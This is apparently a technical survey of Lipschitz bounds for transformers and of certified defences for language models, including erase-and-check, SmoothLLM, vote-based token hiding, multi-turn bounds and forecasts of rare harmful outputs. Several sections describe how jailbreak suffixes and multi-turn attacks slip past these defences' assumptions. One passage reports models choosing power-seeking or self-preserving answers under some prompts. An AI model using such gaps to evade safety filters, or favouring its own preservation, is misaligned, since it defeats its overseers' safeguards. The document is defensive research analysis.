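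Nair credits Yudin and colleagues with an earlier proof that softmax's Lipschitz constant is at most 1/2 in $\ell_2$. Their paper, *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025), proposes a local bound for transformers. Softmax's local slope depends on how attention is distributed. It is close to zero when one token has almost all the weight, and only $1/n$ when all $n$ tokens share the weight equally. A global bound must also cover the worst case, in which two tokens each have half the weight.

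Castin and colleagues also used power iteration to compute the local Lipschitz constant of individual attention layers on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles. The constant typically grew as $n^{1/4}$ with passage length $n$, so it doubled when the passage was 16 times as long. In the trained GPT-2 it could grow faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because longer passages also led to token vectors with larger norms.

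The constant grew as $\sqrt n$ on inputs designed to make it large, such as one long token followed by identical tokens half its length. For two versions of BERT, the tokens in these inputs were about as long as those from real text, so token length alone does not rule them out. But ordinary text doesn't produce a hundred nearly identical tokens, so a local bound around a real passage could be much smaller than the bound for all tokens up to length $R$.

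### Layer normalization

Transformers limit the length of their tokens, usually with layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Every normalized token lies on a fixed ellipsoid, which gives the $R$ that the attention bounds need.

Layer normalization divides by the standard deviation within each token, which can greatly amplify small differences between tokens. Without the learned scale and shift, it turns the token $(1.001, 0.999)$ into $(1, -1)$ and the token $(0.999, 1.001)$ into $(-1, 1)$. The distance between them grows from 0.0028 to 2.8, a gain of 1,000. Brau and colleagues note that this gain grows without limit as the variance within a token approaches zero, just as the gain does when an image is divided by its own standard deviation. RMSNorm, a simpler variant, divides by the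 token's length instead and has the same problem when that length is near zero.

Software usually adds a small number to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With the common choice of $10^{-5}$, the gain cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{10^{-5}} \approx 316$. This makes the Lipschitz constant finite, but still far too large for a useful certificate. Removing the normalization isn't enough, because nothing then limits the size of the tokens that enter attention.

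### How depth multiplies the bound

A transformer block contains two residual branches, one for attention and one for a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. These have the usual bound of $1 + L_h$ for a residual layer $x + h(x)$, so if every branch is 1-Lipschitz, the bound doubles at every branch. A transformer with 24 blocks has 48 branches, so its bound is

$$2^{48} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{14}.$$

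A margin of 10 would then certify an $\ell_2$ radius of about $2.5 \times 10^{-14}$. The bound is exact if every branch returns its input unchanged, because the network then multiplies its input by $2^{48}$. Trained branches are unlikely to reinforce one another so perfectly. If each branch also contained a normalization with a gain of 316, the bound would rise to about $10^{120}$.

Scaling down the branches helps. *LipsFormer* (2023), which describes an image transformer made from Lipschitz components, uses $x + \alpha h(x)$. With $N$ branches, $\alpha = 1/N$ and a constant of at most $\kappa$ for every branch, the product is

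$$\left(1 + \frac{\kappa}{N}\right)^N \le e^\kappa.$$

For 48 branches with $\kappa = 1$, this is 2.7, and adding more branches never takes it above $e \approx 2.72$. But it grows very fast with $\kappa$, reaching about 8,800 for $\kappa = 10$ and about $10^{96}$ for $\kappa = 4{,}850$, the bound for the attention head in the example. So the branches themselves need small Lipschitz constants.

### Replacing the parts

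Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a squared distance, so that the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = -\frac{\|W_Q x_i - W_K x_j\|_2^2}{\sqrt k}.$$

When $W_Q = W_K$, a token gives almost no weight to tokens that are far from it. In the two-token example with all matrices equal to 1, the slope of the first output with respect to $x_1$ never exceeds 1.31, however far apart the tokens are. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can differ, the layer again has no Lipschitz constant, because a query can lie equally close to the keys of two distant tokens. *LipsFormer* points out that setting $W_Q = W_K$ lowers the model's performance.

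The bound for this distance-based attention still grows with the number of tokens $n$, slightly faster than $\sqrt n$ in $\ell_2$ but only about as fast as $\log n$ in $\ell_\infty$. For a single head with 196 tokens, $k = 64$ and all weight norms equal to 1, Kim and colleagues' $\ell_2$ bound is about 24. They used the layer to build invertible networks and tested it on character-level text prediction, so their aim was not to certify robustness.

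*LipsFormer* keeps separate matrices and uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between a query and a key and so cannot grow with their length. It also replaces layer normalization with centring, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. But computing a cosine requires dividing by the lengths of the two vectors, so a small constant $\epsilon$ is needed to keep these lengths away from zero, and the bound then includes $1/\sqrt\epsilon$. Nair's improved formula uses the softmax constant of 1/2, which removes a factor of about 2. With 128 tokens, $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, a typical temperature setting of 12 and weight norms of 1, it gives about $2 \times 10^8$ for one attention layer.

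Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, follow a design by Large and colleagues that keeps the dot product but divides it by $k$ instead of $\sqrt k$. They measure a token by its RMS norm, the square root of the average squared entry, and a sequence by its largest token. In this norm, the constant of attention as a function of the queries $q$, keys $k$ and values $v$ is at most

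$$\max\bigl(1,\; \|v\|\max(\|q\|, \|k\|)\bigr).$$

The output of attention can change because the values change or because the attention weights do. The weights add up to 1, so averaging never enlarges a change in the values. The effect of a change in the weights depends on the norms of the queries, keys and values, and it stays within the bound if none of these norms exceeds 1. Since the same tokens determine the queries, keys and values, the design divides the output by 3 to make the whole operation 1-Lipschitz.

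| Component | *LipsFormer* | Newhouse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | cosine similarity | dot product divided by $k$ |
| Layer normalization | centring only | removed |
| Residual branch | $x + \alpha h(x)$, with a learned $\alpha$ | $\frac{N-1}{N}x + \frac1N h(x)$ |
| Weight norms | set at the start of training | capped after every training step |

### Training a transformer with a cap on its weights

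The last row of the table gives the main contribution of Newhouse and colleagues. A bound that holds at the start of training isn't much use if the weights can grow afterwards.

The method relies on the Muon optimizer, which limits the spectral norm of every weight update to the step size $\eta$. Weight decay, which multiplies the weights by $1 - \lambda\eta$ at each step, then caps their spectral norm at $1/\lambda$, because at that size the shrinkage cancels the largest possible update. AdamW, the usual optimizer for transformers, has no such limit on its updates.

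Weight decay shrinks every singular value in the same proportion, although only the largest ones risk exceeding the cap. The paper therefore introduces a soft cap, which replaces each singular value $\sigma$ with $\sigma - a\sigma^3$ and then adds back $a$ times the cube of the result. With $a = 0.1$, a singular value of 1 shrinks by 2.7%, while a value of 0.2 shrinks by only 0.005%. This takes a few matrix multiplications and doesn't require computing the singular values. Given the step size, one can calculate the smallest $a$ that keeps the norm below the cap.

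Newhouse and colleagues used 2,400 small training runs to compare optimizers and ways of limiting the weights. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at the same Lipschitz bound. They also attacked two simple CIFAR-10 networks without attention, both about 45% accurate. The network with a bound of 15.2 kept more of its accuracy than the one with a bound of 7,619.

Their first transformers had 2 million parameters in three blocks and were trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. One with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the correct character 60% of the time. Its loss on unseen text was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger public baseline. A small bound evidently did not seriously harm performance at this scale, but the comparison does not show that it improves a model, because the baseline used a different optimizer and may not have been well tuned.

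The results were very different for transformers with 145 million parameters trained to predict the next token of web text. An activation here is any number the network computes between its input and output.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion | 148,480 |
| *LipsFormer* design | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 0.7 billion | 61 |
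| Weight norms capped at 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion | 14 |
| Weight norms capped at 8, soft cap | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion | 292 |
| Weight norms capped at 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion | 160 |

To match the baseline, the model needed a Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$ and four times as much training text. The same architecture failed to train without a cap on the weights. The *LipsFormer* figure may be too low, because Newhouse and colleagues used the width of an attention head, 128, where Nair's version of the formula uses the number of tokens.

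Even the bound of 10 would certify very little. It limits the RMS change over all the output scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, two scores can change a lot while the RMS change stays small. If the model's top score led the next by 10, the bound would certify only changes to the input vectors with an RMS norm below about 0.003. The input vectors have norms of up to 1, and an attacker who edits text replaces whole tokens, which can move a vector by up to 2.

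The published bounds would also need the same checks as any certificate. For the models with caps of 1 and 16, the program rescaled weights by an approximate spectral norm, and the weights' actual norms exceeded the cap by about 10%. The larger models also multiply matrices in an 8-bit number format, and the bound ignores the rounding errors.

### Is the true constant large, or only the bound?

A bound of $10^{264}$ could mean that the transformer is extremely sensitive to some input changes, or that the bound is far higher than the transformer's true sensitivity. A better bounding method might certify the same model if the bound is too high, but only different training or a different architecture would help if the model is that sensitive.

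The true Lipschitz constant of a single attention layer is large, so a better bounding method cannot make the bound small. Kim and colleagues proved that the constant is infinite when the tokens are unrestricted. Castin and colleagues constructed artificial inputs for which it also grows with the number of tokens when the token vectors have realistic lengths.

The bound for the whole network appears to be very loose. Newhouse and colleagues observed no activation above 160 in a batch of 393,000 tokens. Their method for computing the bound assumes that each branch enlarges the tokens as much as its weight norms permit, which with a cap of 16 allows token norms of about $10^{20}$ after the 24 branches. The attention bound contains the product of two such norms, so the overestimate is squared in every attention layer. Even if no token norm exceeded 160, the same method would give a bound above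 $10^{100}$, so the assumed growth of activations explains only part of the bound's size. The rest comes from multiplying the worst cases of successive layers, as in ordinary ReLU networks.

Small activations do not prove that the slope is small, as Goodfellow's staircase network shows. The batch is also only a sample, so it could miss steep regions. An attack on the transformer would have given a lower bound on its Lipschitz constant, but Newhouse and colleagues attacked only the CIFAR-10 networks. The constant of their most accurate transformer could therefore be almost anything below $10^{264}$, although a value anywhere near that seems very unlikely.

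The low accuracy of the model with a bound of 10 is ambiguous for the same reason. Predicting web text well may require a function that changes quickly. Alternatively, a smooth enough function may exist, but networks whose weight norms are all at most 1 may be unable to compute it, just as ReLU networks with those norms can compute $|x|/2$ but not $|x|$. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that tighter bounding methods or a different architecture could lead to progress.

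### What researchers have certified so far

In October 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no transformer had been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers more useful for stabilizing training than for certification. Experiments by Newhouse and colleagues fit this view, since their capped models trained stably without layer normalization but had no useful certificate.

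The judgement is correct only for certificates based on a Lipschitz constant of the transformer itself. Randomized smoothing needs no such constant, and Carlini and colleagues used it to certify a transformer on ImageNet. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 1, that transformer's certified accuracy was far higher than LipNeXt's. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) applies differential privacy, the source of the first guarantee for noisy votes, to image transformers. Neither approach has to bound the Lipschitz constant of attention, because the guarantee comes from the noise.

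## What can be certified about generated text and images

The transformer that Carlini and colleagues certified sorts photographs into a fixed list of classes. A model that generates text or images has no such list, so even a small, exact Lipschitz constant would not be enough to certify it. Certification also requires a distance between inputs that reflects their meaning, a finite set of answers with a margin between them, and a definition of a bad output that a program can check.

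### What generated text lacks

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) points out that the usual Lipschitz constant, defined with an $\ell_p$ norm, does not directly apply to text. Researchers often use the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, instead, which is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Edit distance does not measure difference in meaning. "The film is now worth seeing" and "The film is not worth seeing" are one edit apart, while a faithful paraphrase of either may be thirty edits away. If a classifier correctly labels the first sentence as positive, a certificate that its label holds under any single edit would guarantee that it also labels the second sentence as positive, which is wrong.

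An attacker who alters a photograph of a stop sign usually wants people to still see a stop sign, so a limit on the size of the change describes the attack reasonably well. But someone writing a jailbreak, a prompt meant to draw out an answer that the model's developers trained it to refuse, can choose every word and doesn't have to stay close to any original text.

A language model has margins because it scores every token in its vocabulary at each step before picking one. Certifying that a slightly altered prompt produces exactly the same text would require a certified margin at every step. If each step independently had a 99% chance of having one, only about 0.7% of 500-token answers would have one throughout. The guarantee would also be stricter than necessary, since a reworded answer is usually just as good. Most systems also pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce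 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer, and a guarantee for such a system has to limit the probability of a harmful answer.

A program can check directly whether an image classifier has changed its answer, but it has no comparable test for whether text is harmful. Certification schemes for language models therefore rely on a judge, which may be a list of keywords or another neural network, and their guarantees apply to the judge's classification of the text.

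Certification gets harder as prompts and conversations get longer. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a prompt of 100,000 tokens has five billion variants that differ in a single token, and an attacker may have written some of the web pages or documents in it. Risk also accumulates over a conversation, so a model needs a 99.8% chance of staying safe at each turn to have a 90% chance of staying safe through 50 turns.

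### Image generators

An image generator at least has a natural distance between its outputs. Brau and colleagues state the Lipschitz condition for any two spaces with a distance, so a bound on a generator's Lipschitz constant would limit how much its image can change for a given change in its input.

Suppose changing a word moves the prompt's internal vector by 0.5, and the generator draws pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. With a Lipschitz constant of 2, the picture could change by at most 1.0 in $\ell_2$. Spread evenly over all the colour values, this is less than a third of a brightness step each. With a constant of 100, the limit would be 50, which is enough to change every colour value by 14 brightness steps or to completely redraw a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, large enough for a face.

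A Lipschitz bound on the generator would guarantee that a small change in the input changes the picture only slightly, which is useful if the input is noisy. It would not show that the original picture was acceptable, or that a small change in pixels preserves its meaning. A very small Lipschitz constant would also keep the generator from doing its job, because "a cat" and "a car" differ by one character and should produce entirely different pictures.

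### Text classifiers and edit distance

A text classifier has a finite set of answers, so only the distance is missing. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, derive a Lipschitz constant in edit distance for convolutional classifiers that read text character by character. The argument from margin to radius then works as before. If one edit can change the score difference between classes $c$ and $j$ by at most $G_j$, the answer is safe for

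$$\min_{j \ne c} \left\lfloor \frac{f_c(S) - f_j(S)}{G_j} \right\rfloor$$

edits to the text $S$, where the brackets mean rounding down. (If the ratio is an exact whole number, the scores could tie at that distance, so a strict certificate should subtract one.)

Insertions are the main difficulty. Inserting one character at the start shifts every later character, so almost every position differs in a position-by-position comparison. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore use the ERP distance inside the network, where characters have become vectors. This distance is the smallest total over all ways of aligning two sequences, where inserting or deleting a vector adds its length and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them. The classifier sums its hidden vectors over all positions before the last layer, so a shift alone does not change the result.

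For a network with one convolutional layer, the constant is

$$G_j = \|w_c - w_j\|_r \; M(K)\; M(E).$$

$M(E)$ is the largest change that one edit can make to the character vectors, which is either the length of the longest vector or the greatest distance between two of them, whichever is larger. $M(K)$ sums the norms of the filter's matrices, one for each position in its window, because a character appears in several overlapping windows. The first factor compares the last layer's weights for the two classes, using the dual of the norm used for the vectors. Training divides each layer by its constant, which makes the classifier 1-Lipschitz in edit distance.

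The table gives percentages for the version of each classifier that had the most texts certified at two edits. At one edit, Abad Rocamora and colleagues could also test every variant of a text, up to 85,686 for a news item, which gives the exact robust accuracy.

| Texts | Unaltered | One edit, exact | One edit, certified | Two edits, under attack | Two edits, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
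| News items by topic | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 46.5 | 13.9 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| Whole film reviews | 69.6 | 61.0 | 28.7 | 52.2 | 6.8 |
| Real and fake news articles | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 79.3 | 75.3 |

The certificate is close to the exact value only for the news articles, where the test covered just 50 texts. Computing it takes about 0.01 seconds for a news item, compared with 29 seconds for trying every variant. The certificate doesn't depend on any assumption about the attacker's method, so anyone with the weights can check it.

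On sentences from film reviews, the constraint lowered accuracy from about 87% to 67% for the same kind of network, and always giving the same answer would score 56%. The tested networks had a single convolutional layer. Extending the method to transformers would require a bound for attention in this distance and another for the tokenizer, the program that groups characters into tokens, since one edited character can change how it splits a word.

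### Erase-and-check

A filter that screens a language model's prompts is also a classifier, which labels each prompt "safe" or "harmful". Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds a guarantee to any such filter. It deletes tokens from the prompt, runs the filter on the original and every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter calls any of them harmful.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful request, and an attacker appends up to 20 tokens to disguise it. One of the shortened versions is the original request, so the filter flags that version and the system rejects the prompt. This holds for any 20 tokens, however the attacker found them, as long as the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text. The check takes 21 runs of the filter. If the attacker may insert tokens anywhere, the number of runs grows quickly. Covering three insertions in a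 prompt of 100 tokens takes 166,751 runs.

The guarantee in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) covers only the filter. An attack up to a certain strength cannot make the system label a harmful prompt as safe, but the guarantee does not limit how often the system rejects harmless prompts. Lin and colleagues note that the method tends to refuse harmless requests. If the filter wrongly rejected 1% of texts, its errors were independent, and one rejection were enough to block a prompt, 21 runs would reject 19% of harmless prompts.

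The assumption that the filter recognizes the undisguised request is easy to test on a collection of such requests, and the filter's detection rate on them carries over to the system. The guarantee does not cover attacks that rewrite the request instead of adding to it.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies a noisy vote to the language model itself. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A judge decides which responses are jailbreaks, and the system returns a response that agrees with the majority.

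SmoothLLM's certificate, unlike the one from Gaussian smoothing, depends on an assumption about the attack. The attack adds an adversarial suffix to a harmful request, and the certificate assumes that this suffix is $k$-unstable, meaning that the attack always fails once $k$ or more of the suffix's characters have changed. The certificate then follows from the probability that the random changes alter at least $k$ of those characters.

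Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two language models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna, using suffixes from the GCG attack and prompts from the PAIR attack. The success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but did not reach zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with randomly scattered changes, their fitted curve is

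$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013,$$

which levels off at 1.3%. When the changes fall on a run of neighbouring characters, the curve levels off at 4.3%.

They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack with $k$ or more changed characters succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If $X$ is the number of changes that land in the suffix, a single copy then resists the attack with probability

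$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[X \ge k],$$

and the defence succeeds if at least half of the $N$ copies resist. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives back the original certificate.

In the paper's example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24. The fitted curve for the attack's success rate drops below 5% at $k = 6$ changes in the suffix. At least six changes land there with probability 97.8%, so the probability $\alpha$ that one altered copy defeats the attack is at least 0.929, and a vote of ten copies fails at most 0.002% of the time. But if an attacker found a suffix that still worked in 60% of the altered copies, the same formula would guarantee the defence a success rate of only 34%.

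The defender cannot check $\varepsilon$ for a suffix that has not been written yet. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it from average success rates, but their definition applies to each suffix separately. The average also seems to include prompts that failed even before any characters were changed, because the fitted curve starts at 30.5%. Among prompts that work unaltered, the success rate after six changes could therefore be about 14% instead of 4.4%. Their threat model also excludes attackers who adapt the suffix to the altered copies.

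The guarantee therefore covers the model, the judge and the vote together, but it has no radius in the usual sense, because coverage depends on how fragile the attack is rather than on how many edits were made. It covers replacing an entire suffix with a fragile one, but it doesn't cover even a single edit that produces a sturdy attack.

### Repairing the altered prompts

DR-Smoothing, by Lin and colleagues, adds a repair step. After the random changes, it corrects, paraphrases, translates or summarizes each copy so that the model receives ordinary text. This step corresponds to the denoiser in front of an image classifier and is meant to preserve more useful answers to harmless questions.

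Their theorem says that the vote refuses a harmful prompt with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ if a single copy leads to a refusal with probability

$$\alpha \ge \frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac1\varepsilon}.$$

For ten copies and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this requires $\alpha$ to be at least 0.89. The paper calls the bound tight, but an exact calculation shows that 0.70 is enough. The theorem is correct but much weaker than the word "guaranteed" suggests. It shows that most votes are correct if each voter is reliable enough, but nothing establishes that reliability for a new attack. It also doesn't specify a number of edited tokens.

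The paper then tries to derive the reliability $\alpha$ from the share $q$ of the prompt that the defence changes. It writes $\alpha(q) \ge \alpha(0) + Lq$ and calls $L$ a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can rise, so it gives the opposite inequality, $\alpha(q) \le \alpha(0) + Lq$. This upper bound shows how much of the prompt a reliable defence must change, but it cannot show that changing any given share is enough.

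### A "deterministic" certificate from February 2026

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, make the stronger claim of a deterministic certificate that a model stays safe against every variant of a prompt within a provable radius. Their method makes many copies of the prompt, hiding a random part of the user's tokens in each but leaving the system's own instructions visible. The model decides whether to refuse or comply with each copy, and the method takes a vote over these decisions. They also fine-tune the model to recognize harmful requests from fragments.

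This design needs no assumption about how the attack works. Suppose that the prompt has $n$ tokens, each copy shows $k$ of them, and the attacker replaces $r$. A copy shows none of the replaced tokens with probability

$$\rho = \binom{n-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

and on such copies the model behaves exactly as before. The attacker can therefore turn at most a share $1 - \rho$ of the votes.

The certificate is probabilistic because nobody can run all the possible copies. Cheng and colleagues sample 100,000 of them and use a 99.9% confidence bound, as Cohen and colleagues do for images.

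The theorem also contains an error that makes the certificate unsound. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares for the two answers, the proof gives the condition $p_A - p_B > 2(1 - \rho)$, but the theorem states it as $p_A - p_B > 1 - 2\rho$, which lowers the threshold by 1. For example, a model might refuse every prompt unless it sees one particular trigger token. If each copy shows 70% of the tokens and the attacker replaces one token with the trigger, 70% of the copies show it and the vote flips from refusal to compliance. The condition as printed would have certified the original prompt, because its vote was unanimous and $1 > 0.4$.

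The correct condition can hold only if $\rho$ is above one half. The next table compares the median radii in the paper with the largest radius this requirement allows. Its last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Share of tokens shown | Median radius reported | Largest radius possible | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
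| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

The method cannot certify robustness to even one replaced token at the 70% setting that Cheng and colleagues recommend. Even the formula printed in the paper could certify at most 7 replacements at that setting with 100,000 unanimous votes, but the paper reports a median of 8 and averages above 14.

The distance is also narrower than the paper's description, which mentions insertions and deletions. The formula compares prompts position by position, so it counts only replacements. Inserting one token at the start could change every position, and an appended suffix is not covered. With these corrections, the method is still valid, but its radii are small, and it certifies the decision to refuse, not the text that the model writes. The paper also reports that the defence cut the success rate of the GCG attack from 84.2%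 to 1.2%, a measurement that does not depend on the theorem.

### Many turns

All these schemes apply to a single prompt. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tries to bound the probability that a whole conversation stays safe. In each turn, the attacker sees the conversation so far and may then change up to five characters of a reference message.

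If a model stays safe in any one turn with probability at least $p$, it stays safe for $k$ turns with probability at least $p^k$. With $p = 0.95$, this bound is 0.60 after 10 turns and 0.36 after 20. Liu and colleagues show that no better bound holds in general, since the probability can be exactly $p^k$ when turns are independent. To get a better bound, they sort conversation states into four clusters and bound the risk within each cluster and in moving between them.

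The paper also defines a property called safety persistence. A system has this property if, after any turn, the probability that it is still safe and has kept most of its distance from unsafe states is at least $\beta$. The paper claims that $\beta^k$ improves on $p^k$ when $\beta$ is larger than $p$. But under its own definition, $\beta$ cannot be larger than $p$, because being safe and keeping the distance is never more likely than being safe. For Llama 2, the paper reports $\beta = 0.79$ and $p = 0.78$, a difference that can come only from how it estimates them.

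The larger problem is that Liu and colleagues estimate both numbers from 100 samples per cluster, although each is a worst case over all states and all permitted edits. A short text with 34,000 variants with one edit has about $10^{20}$ with five. As with CLEVER, a sample can easily miss the worst of them, so the published figures are only estimates of bounds.

| Model | Bound, 5 turns | Bound, 10 turns | Measured under the Crescendo attack, 10 turns |
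|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

Even if they were proven, the bounds would be weak, because a value of 0.32 allows more than two thirds of ten-turn conversations to end badly. Liu and colleagues present the higher measured values as confirmation, but an attack can only refute a lower bound, not confirm it. Crescendo also changes what the messages say, which the paper acknowledges is outside the five-character limit.

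The schemes differ most in what a user would have to take on trust:

| Scheme | What it certifies | Changes covered | Can the user check the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | a text classifier | 1 or 2 characters in the tests | yes, from the weights |
| Erase-and-check | a filter | a chosen number of added tokens | yes, on known harmful requests |
| SmoothLLM, both versions | the judge's verdict on a vote | any suffix that is fragile enough | only for known attacks |
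| Lin and colleagues | the judge's verdict on a vote | not stated | only for known attacks |
| Cheng and colleagues, corrected | a vote to refuse | 0 to 6 replaced tokens | yes, by sampling |
| Liu and colleagues | the judge's verdict on a conversation | 5 characters per turn | no, it needs a worst case over all states |

### Forecasting rare failures

A developer may want to know how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, which does not require finding the worst case. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extreme value theory to predict this frequency from a small test. It applies the theory to the generator's outputs, whereas CLEVER applies it to gradient norms.

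Each query has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that never produces the behaviour in testing may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. A million such queries have a 63% chance of producing the behaviour at least once.

The forecast concerns the query with the highest probability. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ and assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail, which has no upper limit. The score $\psi_n$ that one query in $n$ exceeds then satisfies

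$$\log\frac1n = a\,\psi_n + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger $n$. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk to two-thirds of its size, and under the fitted line it does so again with every further tenfold increase in $n$.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
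|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | test |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | test |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | forecast |

The tests used 100,000 queries, written by a language model, for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The method used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their base versions. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because that probability is quick to compute.

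The Gumbel method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 in base-10 logarithms, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. A simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. For the share of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold, the Gumbel method's average error was about 0.8, and the simpler method's was between 3.3 and 4.0.

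Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the test had reached a probability of one half, which is when a forecast matters most.

A forecast of this kind assumes that the queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, so it is not a worst-case bound. An attacker doesn't draw prompts from that distribution. If a certain jailbreak would come up by chance once in $10^{12}$ queries, a forecast for a million queries can be accurate without accounting for it, but an attacker who knows the jailbreak can type it in. Jones and colleagues say they did not study adaptive attackers or other shifts between testing and use.

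The fitted line could not give a useful bound in any case, because its predicted maximum approaches 1 as $n$ grows, which means that some query would produce the behaviour almost every time. If its assumption holds, however, the forecast estimates how often the generator itself will fail without limiting how much the queries differ from one another, which none of the certificates can do.

### The specification problem

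Filters are the main reason to think certificates for language models can become useful. A filter has two outputs and a margin, and its developers can design it for certification from the start, so much of the work on image classifiers applies to it. Certified accuracy on images rose for years as researchers improved the layers, losses and data, while work on edit-distance certificates has only just begun. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite earlier methods that verify transformer classifiers against synonym substitution. Erase-and-check already gives a guarantee against added tokens, which a better filter would directly improve.

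Certificates based on hiding tokens have less room for improvement. Certifying against 20 replaced tokens would require each copy to show at most 3.4% of the prompt, or about 7 tokens out of 200, and no amount of training will let a model reliably recognize a request from so few tokens.

The opposing argument is that better bounds don't address the main obstacle, the specification problem, which is that nobody has a definition of harmful output that a program can apply. Every certificate that refers to harm relies on a judge to identify it, so the judge's errors affect what is certified. When Liu and colleagues replaced the keyword list that defined "unsafe" with a neural classifier and left the model unchanged, the bound for Llama 2 over five turns fell from 0.36 to 0.33, while measured safety under Crescendo rose from 55% to 59%. If a judge misses a harmful request altogether, a certificate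 at that request proves that the judge will still miss it after small edits.

A certificate covering every text within five tokens of each known harmful request would still miss most ways of asking for the same thing. A distance that placed all these phrasings close together would have to measure similarity of meaning. A neural network can estimate that, but an attacker can then search for texts on which the network is wrong.

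The objection defeats any claim that a generator will produce nothing harmful. It is weaker against narrower claims, which need no general definition of harm. An example is the claim that a filter which catches a request will still catch it after an attacker adds up to 20 tokens.

Some bad outputs can be defined exactly, so an ordinary program can block them without any certificate for the model. For example, if a language model can issue payments, a program can reject every payment to an account that is not on an approved list. This works for every prompt and any length of conversation, and it doesn't require a measure of distance between prompts.
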